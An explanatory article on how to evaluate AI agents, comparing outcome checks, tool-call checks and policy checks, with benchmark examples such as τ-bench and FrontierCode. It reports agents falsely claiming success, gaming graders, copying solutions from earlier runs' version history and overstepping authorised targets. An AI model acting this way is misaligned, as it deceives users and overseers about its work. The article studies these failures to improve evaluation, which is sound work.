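# Choosing what to check when evaluating AI agents: final results, tool calls or policy compliance

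## What can be checked when an AI agent does a task?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model decides what to do next and acts on its surroundings by calling tools. Willison complains in *Building effective agents* that people use the word in several senses, and recommends a definition from Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic: in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". That definition excludes programs that run a model through the same fixed steps every time. Because an agent chooses its own steps, two attempts at the same request can differ in almost every step, so evaluators have to decide which parts of an attempt to check.

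### Tools, runs and end states

A tool is a function that the agent can call by giving its name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns a result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark built around such calls. The agent talks to a simulated customer and works on a company database through a small set of functions. A read call only fetches information, as `get_reservation_details` does in the airline part of the benchmark, and a write call changes data, as `cancel_reservation` does. An agent can make any number of read calls, in any order, without changing the database.

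In τ-bench, tools that only read data are clearly separated from tools that change it, because the benchmark's designers wrote every tool. Elsewhere, the distinction can be less reliable. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author mark it as read-only, but the mark is only a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files through it. Comparing the data before and after the task is a more reliable way to find out what changed.

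A task is one test case: a request, a starting environment and criteria for success. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the trajectory is the full record of that run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) includes the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the environment's responses in the trajectory. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, also includes the user's messages, file edits and the final state of the code. It helps to treat the end state separately, as the condition of the environment (database, files, applications) when the run is over.

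The agent's closing message is a claim about the end state, and it can be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that writes "Your flight has been booked." The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed, using τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 1,730 runs that failed the benchmark's scoring, 616 (36%) were false successes, in which the agent closed by asserting that the job was done. The share was 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could verify the state independently. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases such as "all set", and a human reading of 200 of them agreed with the classification in 91.5% of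 cases. Another 361 failures had closings too ambiguous to classify. False successes made up about 6% of all 9,876 runs.

Many agents also work under a policy, meaning written rules on what the agent must, may and must not do. The airline policy in τ-bench, for instance, forbids changes to basic economy tickets. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the call returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the agent. The free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the agent fills in how many bags the customer has to pay for. The rules an evaluation has to test are mostly the ones the tools don't enforce.

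### Three kinds of check

An outcome check examines the final answer, product or end state, regardless of how the agent got there. In τ-bench, for example, the final database must exactly match the one the task's author expects, and the agent's messages must contain any facts the customer asked for, such as the amount saved. The usual outcome check for a coding agent is a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

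A tool-sequence check compares the agent's tool calls, including their arguments and order, with an expected sequence, either strictly or loosely.

A policy check tests whether the agent's actions and statements followed the policy. The evidence needed depends on the rule. Checking a spending limit may take only the arguments of one call, but checking that the customer agreed before a return takes the conversation. Yao and colleagues concede that a full score under their own method "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success, because an agent could issue the correct return without asking the customer to confirm it.

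Researchers describing agent quality in general have divided it in similar ways. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates task completion, capabilities such as tool use and planning, and compliance with rules. Podivilov and colleagues separately score the end result, obedience to the user's instructions and the handling of tools, because developers could not tell from a single score which problem to fix. One agent can follow every instruction and still fail the tests, while another can misuse its tools and still give a plausible answer.

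### One refund, three runs

The following example is constructed. It resembles an illustration that Anthropic gives, simplified so that the checks come apart clearly.

A support agent works for an online shop. Its policy allows it to refund up to $100 and requires it to verify the customer's identity before any refund. Three of its five tools make read calls: `verify_identity` compares details from the customer with the stored account, `get_order` fetches an order, and `search_faq` searches the help pages. The other two make write calls: `issue_refund` records a refund, and `send_confirmation` puts an email in the outbox. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The customer is the account holder, and the right end state is one $60 refund on that order and one confirmation email.

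Three runs reach exactly that end state. The task's author has written down the calls of the orderly run as the expected sequence.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Outcome check | Exact tool-sequence check | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_confirmation` | pass | pass | pass |
| Unusual but permitted | `search_faq`, `get_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund`, `send_confirmation` | pass | fail | pass |
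| Unverified | `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_confirmation` | pass | fail | fail |

The outcome check cannot distinguish the three runs, since the database and the outbox are the same in each. The exact tool-sequence check distinguishes the orderly run from the other two, but does not distinguish the harmless detour from the run that skipped the identity check. Only the policy check singles out the run that skipped the identity check. The detour broke no rule, because the policy restricts refunds and has no rule about looking up an order first.

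Small changes to the example change which checks pass. If `verify_identity` had returned "no match" and the agent had issued the refund anyway, the calls would still be in the expected order, so a check on their names alone would pass a run that broke the policy. A policy check therefore has to examine what the tool returned. If the agent had instead verified the customer and written "your refund has been issued" without calling `issue_refund`, the policy check would pass because there would be no refund to break a rule. The outcome check would catch the failure, provided that it used the database rather than the closing message as evidence.

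### The test oracle

In software testing, whatever decides whether an execution was correct is called a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. A 1981 passage that DevelopSense quotes gives Howden's definition of an oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, which may consist of final values or "intermediate traces of selected variables". The choice between checking a result and checking the steps that led to it is therefore much older than AI agents.

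Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function D that takes a sequence of inputs and observations, a, and returns true or false. The observations can include the contents of a database. The ground truth, G, is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which means it never accepts a bad run (a false pass). It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), which means it never rejects a good run (a false fail). In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

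Success in the refund task here means issuing the right refund within the policy. Over the three runs in the table, the outcome check is complete but unsound, because it accepts the unverified run. The exact tool-sequence check is sound but incomplete, because it rejects the unusual run. The policy check judges all three correctly, but this is partly luck, because it would also accept a run in which the agent did nothing.

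Agents are harder to test than conventional software. Huo and colleagues point out that a conventional test can often fix one expected output for one input, whereas an agent may answer the same request in different, equally acceptable ways. The test oracle, which decides whether a run passes, must therefore accept this variation and still detect real failures. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports from agent software, concludes that an oracle cannot rely on the agent's final response alone and proposes checking the agent's claims against the recorded trajectory. Because the oracle itself can be faulty, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, counts validating it as part of the testing problem.

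### Code, language models and people as graders

The grader is the code, model or person that applies a check and returns a verdict. Choosing a grader is separate from choosing a check. For example, a few lines of code can compare two databases or confirm that `verify_identity` returned a match before `issue_refund` ran.

Graders written as code are fast, cheap to run and reproducible, and developers can find out why one gave a wrong verdict. The graders that Podivilov and colleagues use for coding tasks include programs that run the project's tests, look for errors in the source, and confirm that the agent changed no files outside an allowed set. But code graders are rigid and can reject correct answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. The evaluation had several faults, including a grader that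 rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive setup.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the evidence and returns a verdict. It can assess a free-form report or the tone of a conversation, where there is no single correct answer to match. It costs more than code, may give a different verdict when run again, and needs calibration against human experts. Findings on its accuracy vary widely. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave the judge notes on what each task required and found agreement with a human rater of 0.84 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports agreement of 0.851 on 50 sampled turns with three experts who used the same written rubric as the judge.

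Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a judge on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, giving it only the transcripts. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of runs, so a judge can be consistent and still wrong. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy. The benchmark failed the run based on a comparison of end states, but the judge passed it based on a conversation that ended politely.

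Developers still calibrate the other graders against human judgment, which Anthropic describes as the gold standard, though slow and expensive. Podivilov and colleagues found human annotation of long coding sessions exhausting and error-prone. From small, informal trials, they also had the impression that their annotators agreed with one another no better than with an LLM judge.

Im and a second person independently labelled 120 runs. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with the policy. After they met to settle the criterion, agreement on compliance rose to 74%, with a kappa of just 0.31. If two careful readers of the same policy document disagree that often, evaluators need a more precise rule for compliance before they can treat human labels as ground truth.

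### Repeated runs

Since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, one run is weak evidence of reliability. Evaluators use two measures for repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent runs at a task, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above 98%. pass@k suits work where someone can pick out the one good attempt, such as code with a thorough test suite, while pass^k suits customer service, where every customer gets one attempt.

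To estimate pass^k and pass@k, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. For each task, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and that of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages each estimate over the tasks.

Pass^k has to be computed for each task and then averaged, because tasks differ in difficulty. In the 2024 experiments of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail runs. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of 2%, but the measured figure was about 25%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is still large for recent coding agents. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. Many papers nevertheless report only pass@1, too often from a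 single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

Both measures treat any run the grader accepts as a success, so the grader's errors affect them too. Suppose the refund agent reaches the right end state every time but skips the identity check in one run out of four. Its pass^3 is 100% under the outcome check but 42% under the policy check.

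## How does the meaning of success change from task to task?

An agent that issues a refund without checking the customer's identity has failed if the shop's policy requires that step. When an agent looks up a company's revenue, it rarely matters which page it opened first. So before choosing what to check, an evaluator has to decide what success means for the task and whether the evidence for it is in the answer, in a product such as a report or a code change, in the end state, or only in the trajectory.

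A varied suite needs a separate definition of success for each task. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets separate criteria for each of 100 tasks in customer service and creative work. The criteria cover the output's format, its content (judged by a model that can read images) and the agent's use of tools. The team generated them from the request, the rules and the expected output, then reviewed them all by hand. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. If a task had ten criteria and an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only 35% of runs. The best of 15 models, Qwen3.5-Plus, passed 41% of the tasks. People passed 94%, so the criteria can be met. The models are from an older generation (Claude Opus 4.6, for example, when the current Opus is 5.5).

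### Questions with one right answer

When the task is to answer a question, success is a correct answer, so the evaluator checks the answer itself. Anthropic gives the example "What was Company X's Q3 revenue?", which an evaluator can grade by exact match. BrowseComp is a benchmark of this type. Its questions take long research on the open web, but their answers are easy to verify. The agent only reads information, so the state of the database afterward doesn't show whether the answer was right.

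A correct figure doesn't show whether the agent found it in a company filing, remembered it from training or guessed. Someone settling a bet needs only the right figure, but an analyst who will ask again next quarter needs an agent that looks things up, because next quarter's figure is not in the model's memory. For some tasks in TOBench, the grader therefore searches the log of tool calls to confirm that the agent relied on what the tools returned.

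Correct answers can also change over time, as they do for tasks about weather, prices or web pages, so a stored answer key eventually rejects correct answers. For such tasks, TOBench's graders can repeat the query, and TOBench recommends grading soon after the run.

### Code changes

For code, success usually means the tests pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent a reported issue from a popular Python project. The agent succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

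Even when a change passes sound tests, a project's maintainers may refuse to merge it into the main code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The estimate allows for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their changes in response to review comments, as a human developer would.

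Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, defines success as the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented the company's benchmark in June in *Introducing FrontierCode*, arguing that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions.

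Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) raised the standard. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, working from projects they maintain. Some of their criteria are blocking, so a change that fails any one of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum over the rubric.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part that the issue doesn't mention, a change that repairs only the first part would pass a test written from the issue, but a maintainer would expect the agent to find the second bug too. Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent builds a faster version of part of a graph library. The prompt lists which features to leave out, describes the hidden correctness test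 and requires a 5,000-fold speed-up. The agent succeeds at that task by meeting the requirements in the prompt, while a maintainer also has unwritten expectations.

Cognition's standard is in some respects stricter than actual practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, and review often found subtle edge cases in the adopted changes. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole in the adopted code.

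Current models still fall well short of a full score. At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The other six models scored between 17.7% and 28.6%. On version 1.1, the same eight models had scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. The stricter criteria may have caused the drop, but so may the larger tasks, whose reference solutions modify 67% more files on average. In Anthropic's November launch comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable ran at the "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at "Medium", so the gap is weak evidence of how they would compare at equal effort.

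The 49.1% figure is an average of partial scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points elsewhere, so the share that clears all the blocking criteria must be at least as high as the score.

A third definition of success for code is outperforming a rival program. For FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley, the designers took 48 computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that does better than the original code. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the papers. A fast but unreadable program could meet this definition and still be unfit to merge.

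Under all these definitions, most of the evidence is in the final code, provided that someone both runs it and reads it. A reader can find the neglected second bug there, but may not be able to tell where a solution came from. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier runs. The resulting code can be perfectly good, and only the trajectory shows how the agent arrived at it.

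### Changes to records

An agent that handles refunds, bookings or cancellations should change the right records and no others, follow the policy, and tell the customer the truth. Evaluators can check the record changes in the database, but much of the evidence for the other two requirements is in the trajectory.

Anthropic's sketch of an evaluation for refunding a frustrated customer checks both the result and how the agent reached it. Code confirms that the database lists the refund as processed and the support ticket as resolved. Other code searches the trajectory for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. An LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its response on the policy it had fetched. The conversation is limited to ten turns. Anthropic included this many criteria for illustration and expects real evaluations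 to use fewer. The criteria also differ in importance. An eleventh turn takes a little more time, while a missing identity check could send money to a thief, so a designer should hesitate to treat them as equal grounds for failing a run.

An agent can fail seriously and still leave the database exactly as it should be. It may skip the identity check, act without the customer's consent, or give the customer a false reason for a fee. It may also open another customer's order along the way, which changes nothing in the database but can still be a breach of privacy.

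People can also disagree about which end state is right. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that led to a better solution for the customer than the expected one. An airline might well call that a failure.

### Requests to refuse or hand over

Sometimes the agent succeeds by leaving the records alone. Suppose a customer of the lamp shop asks for a $150 refund, above the agent's $100 limit, and the policy requires the agent to pass such requests to a human colleague. The right end state contains no refund and one new ticket in the colleague's queue. If the policy instead required the agent to refuse the request, the right end state would be the same as the starting state.

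An unchanged database is weak evidence of success, because an agent that does nothing, crashes or refuses for an invented reason also leaves the database unchanged. So does an agent that tries to issue a refund that the policy forbids but gets an error from the tool. To tell these runs apart, an evaluator has to read the conversation and the attempted calls. For a hand-off, the evaluator also has to check the ticket, because a colleague who receives an empty one has to start the conversation again.

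If a test suite contained only forbidden requests, an agent that refused everything would score well. The suite also needs similar requests that are permitted, such as a $95 refund, where the agent has to act.

When a task is impossible, success means stopping and saying so. OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models overstep the limits of their assignment when the task is very hard or can't be done at all. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A grader that checked only whether the model reached its goal could have counted some of those oversteps as successes. The result covers only one kind of overstepping, though, and a model that stays within its authorised target may still claim to have finished an impossible task.

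### Open-ended reports and creative work

A market scan, a report on a company that a client wants to buy and a scientific review need different standards of completeness and sourcing. Anthropic points out that evaluators can judge a report only relative to its purpose, and that even then experts may disagree about whether it is comprehensive. It suggests splitting the evaluation into narrower checks: whether the retrieved sources support each claim, whether the report contains the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative or just the first the search returned.

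The report is the main evidence, but checking whether its claims are supported also requires looking at the agent's trajectory. An agent can cite a page it never opened, and if the page happens to support the claim, a reader who follows the link will find nothing wrong.

The video-editing company Descript faced a similar problem, since there are many good ways to edit the same recording. Its team built evaluations around three criteria: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". Each criterion needs different evidence. For the first, an evaluator can check whether the run changed parts of the project that the user didn't mention. The second depends on the request, and the third is a matter of taste, so Descript needed a considered standard for it. The team started by grading manually, then moved to LLM judges that used criteria from the product team and were periodically calibrated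 against human judgment.

LLM judges can give credit for open-ended work that an agent never did. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *OmniStepBench* from 233 tasks in 22 earlier benchmarks and assigned each task a scoring method. Code grades deterministic answers and files, an LLM judge with a hand-written rubric grades open-ended work, and tasks with both get a weighted mixture of the two scores. In pilot experiments, the judge gave credit for empty outputs and for runs in which the agent did nothing substantial. The team therefore wrote rules to flag suspicious scores and had a second judge, from a different model family, check the flagged scores against the trajectory and the files. This audit removed 143 positive scores over 9,218 runs. That is a small share, but the audit covered only scores that involved the judge and cancelled a score only when none of it was supported, so partly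 undeserved credit would have remained.

### Work through a screen or in the physical world

Some agents use software as a person would, with screenshots, clicks and typing. The final screen is poor evidence that they succeeded. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, also checks the data behind the website to confirm, for example, that the agent placed an order rather than just reaching a confirmation page. OSWorld covers a whole operating system, and its grading scripts inspect files, application settings, databases and elements of the interface.

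Checks of the final state miss actions that don't affect it, such as deleting the wrong file and then restoring it, or opening a private document while looking for the right one.

With physical objects, the evaluator also has to decide when to check for success. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. They scored 21 of the 25 tasks by the final physical state, such as three blocks in a stack. The other four depend on whether an event occurred during the run: striking a block with a hammer, pressing a bell, pressing a stapler, and pouring balls from a small bin into a large one. A bell looks much the same whether or not the robot has pressed it, so the final scene can't show whether the robot succeeded. The balls do stay in the large bin, but Lyu and colleagues kept the event rule for pouring from RoboTwin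 2.0, the earlier benchmark they built on. They added a requirement that the robot finish with the small bin above the table.

RoboTwin 2.0 records a success as soon as the required condition holds, so a robot asked to stack blocks passes even if it then knocks them over. The same run would fail under CodeActionBench's rule, which requires the stack to last until the end of the run.

Lyu and colleagues also loosened checks that enforced choices the instructions had left open. RoboTwin 2.0 required a particular arm to open the laptop and a particular place for each of two shoes. The new checks accept either arm and either arrangement. Where the instruction prescribed a method, they made the check stricter. For example, when the task is to lift a roller with both arms, both grippers must be in contact with it. How the agent does a task is part of success only when the request specifies it,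 and the evaluator has no good reason to test it otherwise.

Across nine combinations of model and software, success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. The agents never saw the benchmark's verdict and had to judge for themselves whether they had finished. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's own software, claimed success in 13 of its 38 failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 of 20. False claims of success therefore occur in robot tasks as well as in customer service. A completed motion can mislead the agent here, because in many failed runs the robot carried out motions as commanded without putting the object where it belonged.

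### Tests of tool choice itself

Some evaluations measure how well an agent decides whether to call a tool. When Anthropic added web search to Claude.ai, the model had to search when a question called for it and answer from memory otherwise. The team wrote test queries of both kinds, including questions about the weather, which require a search, and "who founded Apple?", which does not. An agent that searches for Apple's founders will still give the right answer. Neither that answer nor the end state shows that the search was unnecessary, so the evaluator has to check the trajectory for a search call.

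A suite needs both kinds of query. An agent that always searches would score 100% on a suite of weather questions, and developers who tuned their agent on that suite would push it towards searching for almost everything. On an even mixture, the same agent would score 50%, but so would an agent that never searches, so reporting the two halves separately is more useful than giving a single figure. Anthropic found the balance difficult and needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation. Labelling the queries is part of the difficulty, since many fall between asking about the weather and asking who founded Apple. For tasks in general, Anthropic recommends writing them so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which would exclude many of these borderline queries.

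An agent may complete a task but waste time or money by choosing the wrong tool. Anthropic's browser agent can extract a page's text, which is fast but can use a lot of the model's input, or work from screenshots, which is slower but often cheaper. Extracting the text is more efficient for summarising a Wikipedia article, while screenshots are more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon. Anthropic built evaluations to check whether the agent picked the right method in each context.

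### Where success shows

Many real requests combine several of these kinds. For example, a traveller may ask a question about the baggage allowance and then change a flight, which updates records. The table gives the evidence for each part.

| Kind of task | What success is | Where the evidence lies | Failures that leave no trace in the end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one right answer | The answer is correct | The answer; the trajectory, if the answer must come from a source | A wrong answer; a lucky guess |
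| Code change | The tests pass, a maintainer would merge the change, or the program beats a rival | The product, when someone both runs and reads it | Copying a solution left over from an earlier run |
| Change to records | The agent changes the right records and no others, keeps to the policy and tells the truth | The end state for the changes; the trajectory for the rest | A missing identity check or consent; a false statement; a look at someone else's order |
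| Refusal or hand-off | The agent makes no forbidden change and gives a true reason or passes the case to a person | The end state for forbidden changes and tickets; the trajectory for the reason and for attempted calls | Doing nothing; an invented reason; a forbidden attempt that a tool blocked |
| Open-ended report or creative work | The product serves its purpose and has support for its claims | The product, read alongside the sources in the trajectory | Citing a page that the agent never opened |
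| Work through a screen or in the physical world | Files, settings or objects are in the right condition, or a required event occurred | The end state; a record of events during the run | A bell that the robot never pressed; damage that the agent undid |
| Test of tool choice | The agent calls a tool when the task needs it and otherwise leaves it alone | The trajectory | A needless search; a costly method where a cheap one would do |

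## What do checks on the final result catch and miss?

Most agent benchmarks grade the final result, since a capable agent can reach a good result in many ways. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws that could produce wrong verdicts on whether an agent had completed the task. Some checks gave points to agents that had done nothing, and others marked correct work as wrong. The kinds of mistakes a check makes depend largely on how it works.

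### Matching an answer

The simplest outcome check compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Whole-string matching requires the two to be identical, so it can reject "4.2 billion dollars" when the stored answer is "$4.2bn". Substring matching requires only that the response contain the stored answer, so it tolerates extra words. But if the stored answer is "Canberra", it would also accept "the capital is not Canberra" or a list of every city in Australia. An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase or a negation, but Zhu and colleagues advise testing it in a pilot first.

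The grader has to find the answer in the response before it can check it. The grader for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, expects the answer to start with "Answer:", so an agent that solves a problem but formats its answer differently may get no credit. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Stating the format in the task removes most of the unfairness, because an agent that then ignores it has failed to follow an instruction.

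WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, passed some replies that its answer checks should have failed. Its substring matching passed any reply that contained the right answer, even if the rest was irrelevant. Its LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults in answer grading raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

### Running tests

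SWE-bench Verified uses two groups of tests to grade an agent's fix for a reported bug. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, which catches a change that doesn't repair the bug. The pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must still pass afterward, which catches a fix that breaks something else.

Tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass without a correct change on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong. When leading agents have similar scores, a few false passes are enough to reorder them.

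Automatically generated test inputs help only if they vary in the ways that matter. KernelBench tests agent-written programs for graphics chips on arrays of random numbers. The arrays' shape and memory layout stayed the same across tests, so programs that would have failed on other shapes or layouts passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points.

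Tests can also be too strict. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a detail of the original fix, such as the wording of an error message, that wasn't in the bug report. The same suite can therefore pass bad changes on some tasks and fail good ones on others. Even if these errors balanced out in the average score, the results for those runs would still be wrong.

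### Comparing the final database

When an agent changes records, the evaluator can compare the database it leaves with the one it should have left. τ-bench does this in three steps. The task's author first writes down the correct write calls, and the result of those calls on the starting data is the goal database. When the conversation ends, the grader checks whether the agent's database is identical to the goal. It then searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The reward that Yao and colleagues define is the product of the two results:

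r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the databases match, and r_output is 1 if the messages contain all the required information. Each is 0 otherwise. Because the rule multiplies them, a run has to pass both checks.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants the one that saves more, and she asks for both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the only correct write call returns the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain both figures. The table applies the rule to four possible runs.

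| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but states only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States both amounts but makes the exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both amounts and returns the bottle without asking for confirmation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last run is the false pass that Yao and colleagues concede their rule allows.

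The comparison checks changes to data thoroughly. It catches a return refunded to the wrong card, a missing cancellation or an extra cancellation, and it also catches changes that the task's author never thought to test for.

An exact comparison is fair only if there is one right end state, so Yao and colleagues revised the simulated customer's instructions to ensure that. If the instructions didn't mention a preferred payment method, for example, the customer might name a different card in each run, and the right database would change with it. To find such problems, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked each task with a zero or low success rate. The resulting customers have unusually definite preferences. A request like "find me a nice hotel near the station" could have several right bookings, and comparing against a single goal database would fail most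 of the good runs.

#### The agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent on τ-bench that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something that can't be done, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal doesn't change the database, so an agent that does nothing also matches the goal database, and r_action is 1. These tasks don't require the agent to give the customer any particular information, so r_output is also 1.

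An agent built on GPT-4o scored about 35% on the same airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. It must therefore have failed some of the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, which means it changed data it should have left alone. The refusal tasks catch that error, even though an agent can also pass them by doing nothing.

An agent could also pass some tasks by sending the customer the entire database, because the required information was text copied word for word from it. This was true of 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. Together, the two faults could give an agent 40% on the airline tasks even if it couldn't apply the airline's rules. Running such trivial agents on a new suite and reporting their scores as a baseline takes little effort. A score of 45% is much weaker evidence of ability if a silent agent scores 38% than if it scores zero.

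### Asserting parts of the state

An evaluator can write assertions, each of which tests one condition on the end state, instead of comparing whole databases. In the refund example with the broken lamp, one assertion could require a single $60 refund on the order and another a single email in the outbox. Assertions can pass despite harmless differences, such as the time of the refund or the wording of a note, which an exact comparison would count as errors. But they also miss errors they don't test for. If the agent had also changed the customer's delivery address, both assertions would still pass.

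Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the parts of the state that should stay the same as well as the parts that should change. They also recommend accepting every end state that a successful run could produce and making the required state complex enough that a random or trivial change is unlikely to produce it. One way to follow this advice is to check for the required changes, list the few fields that may vary, and require everything else to match the starting data.

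An assertion can also test for a sign of success that can appear even when the agent has failed. This happened in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the agent plants a command that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is true, then infers the answer from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database log. But a command can appear in the log without running, so agents passed by putting the word anywhere in a query. The check overestimated performance by 32.5%. Another assertion tested whether the attacked website had contacted a forbidden server, but the agent could reach that server directly from its own network. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this shortcut.

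Checks that rely on live websites can fail successful runs when the sites change. OSWorld's graders often find page elements by their position or label in the page's code. By 2025, site changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Frozen copies of the sites would have avoided the problem, but the agent would have been tested on an older web.

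### When there is no database to inspect

State comparison needs working tools and a real database, which take a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the payments company PayPal that takes less work. Language models simulate the customer and the tools, and another model infers what state the database would be in, called the proxy state.

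Each task starts from a written scenario that gives the customer's goal, facts about the customer, the starting state of the system, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker works out the proxy state, which changes only if the call was a write and the simulated tool reported success. The tracker rereads the whole history each time instead of updating its previous version, so an early mistake is less likely to carry forward. At the end, an LLM judge compares the proxy state and the conversation with the scenario. It decides whether the agent achieved the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

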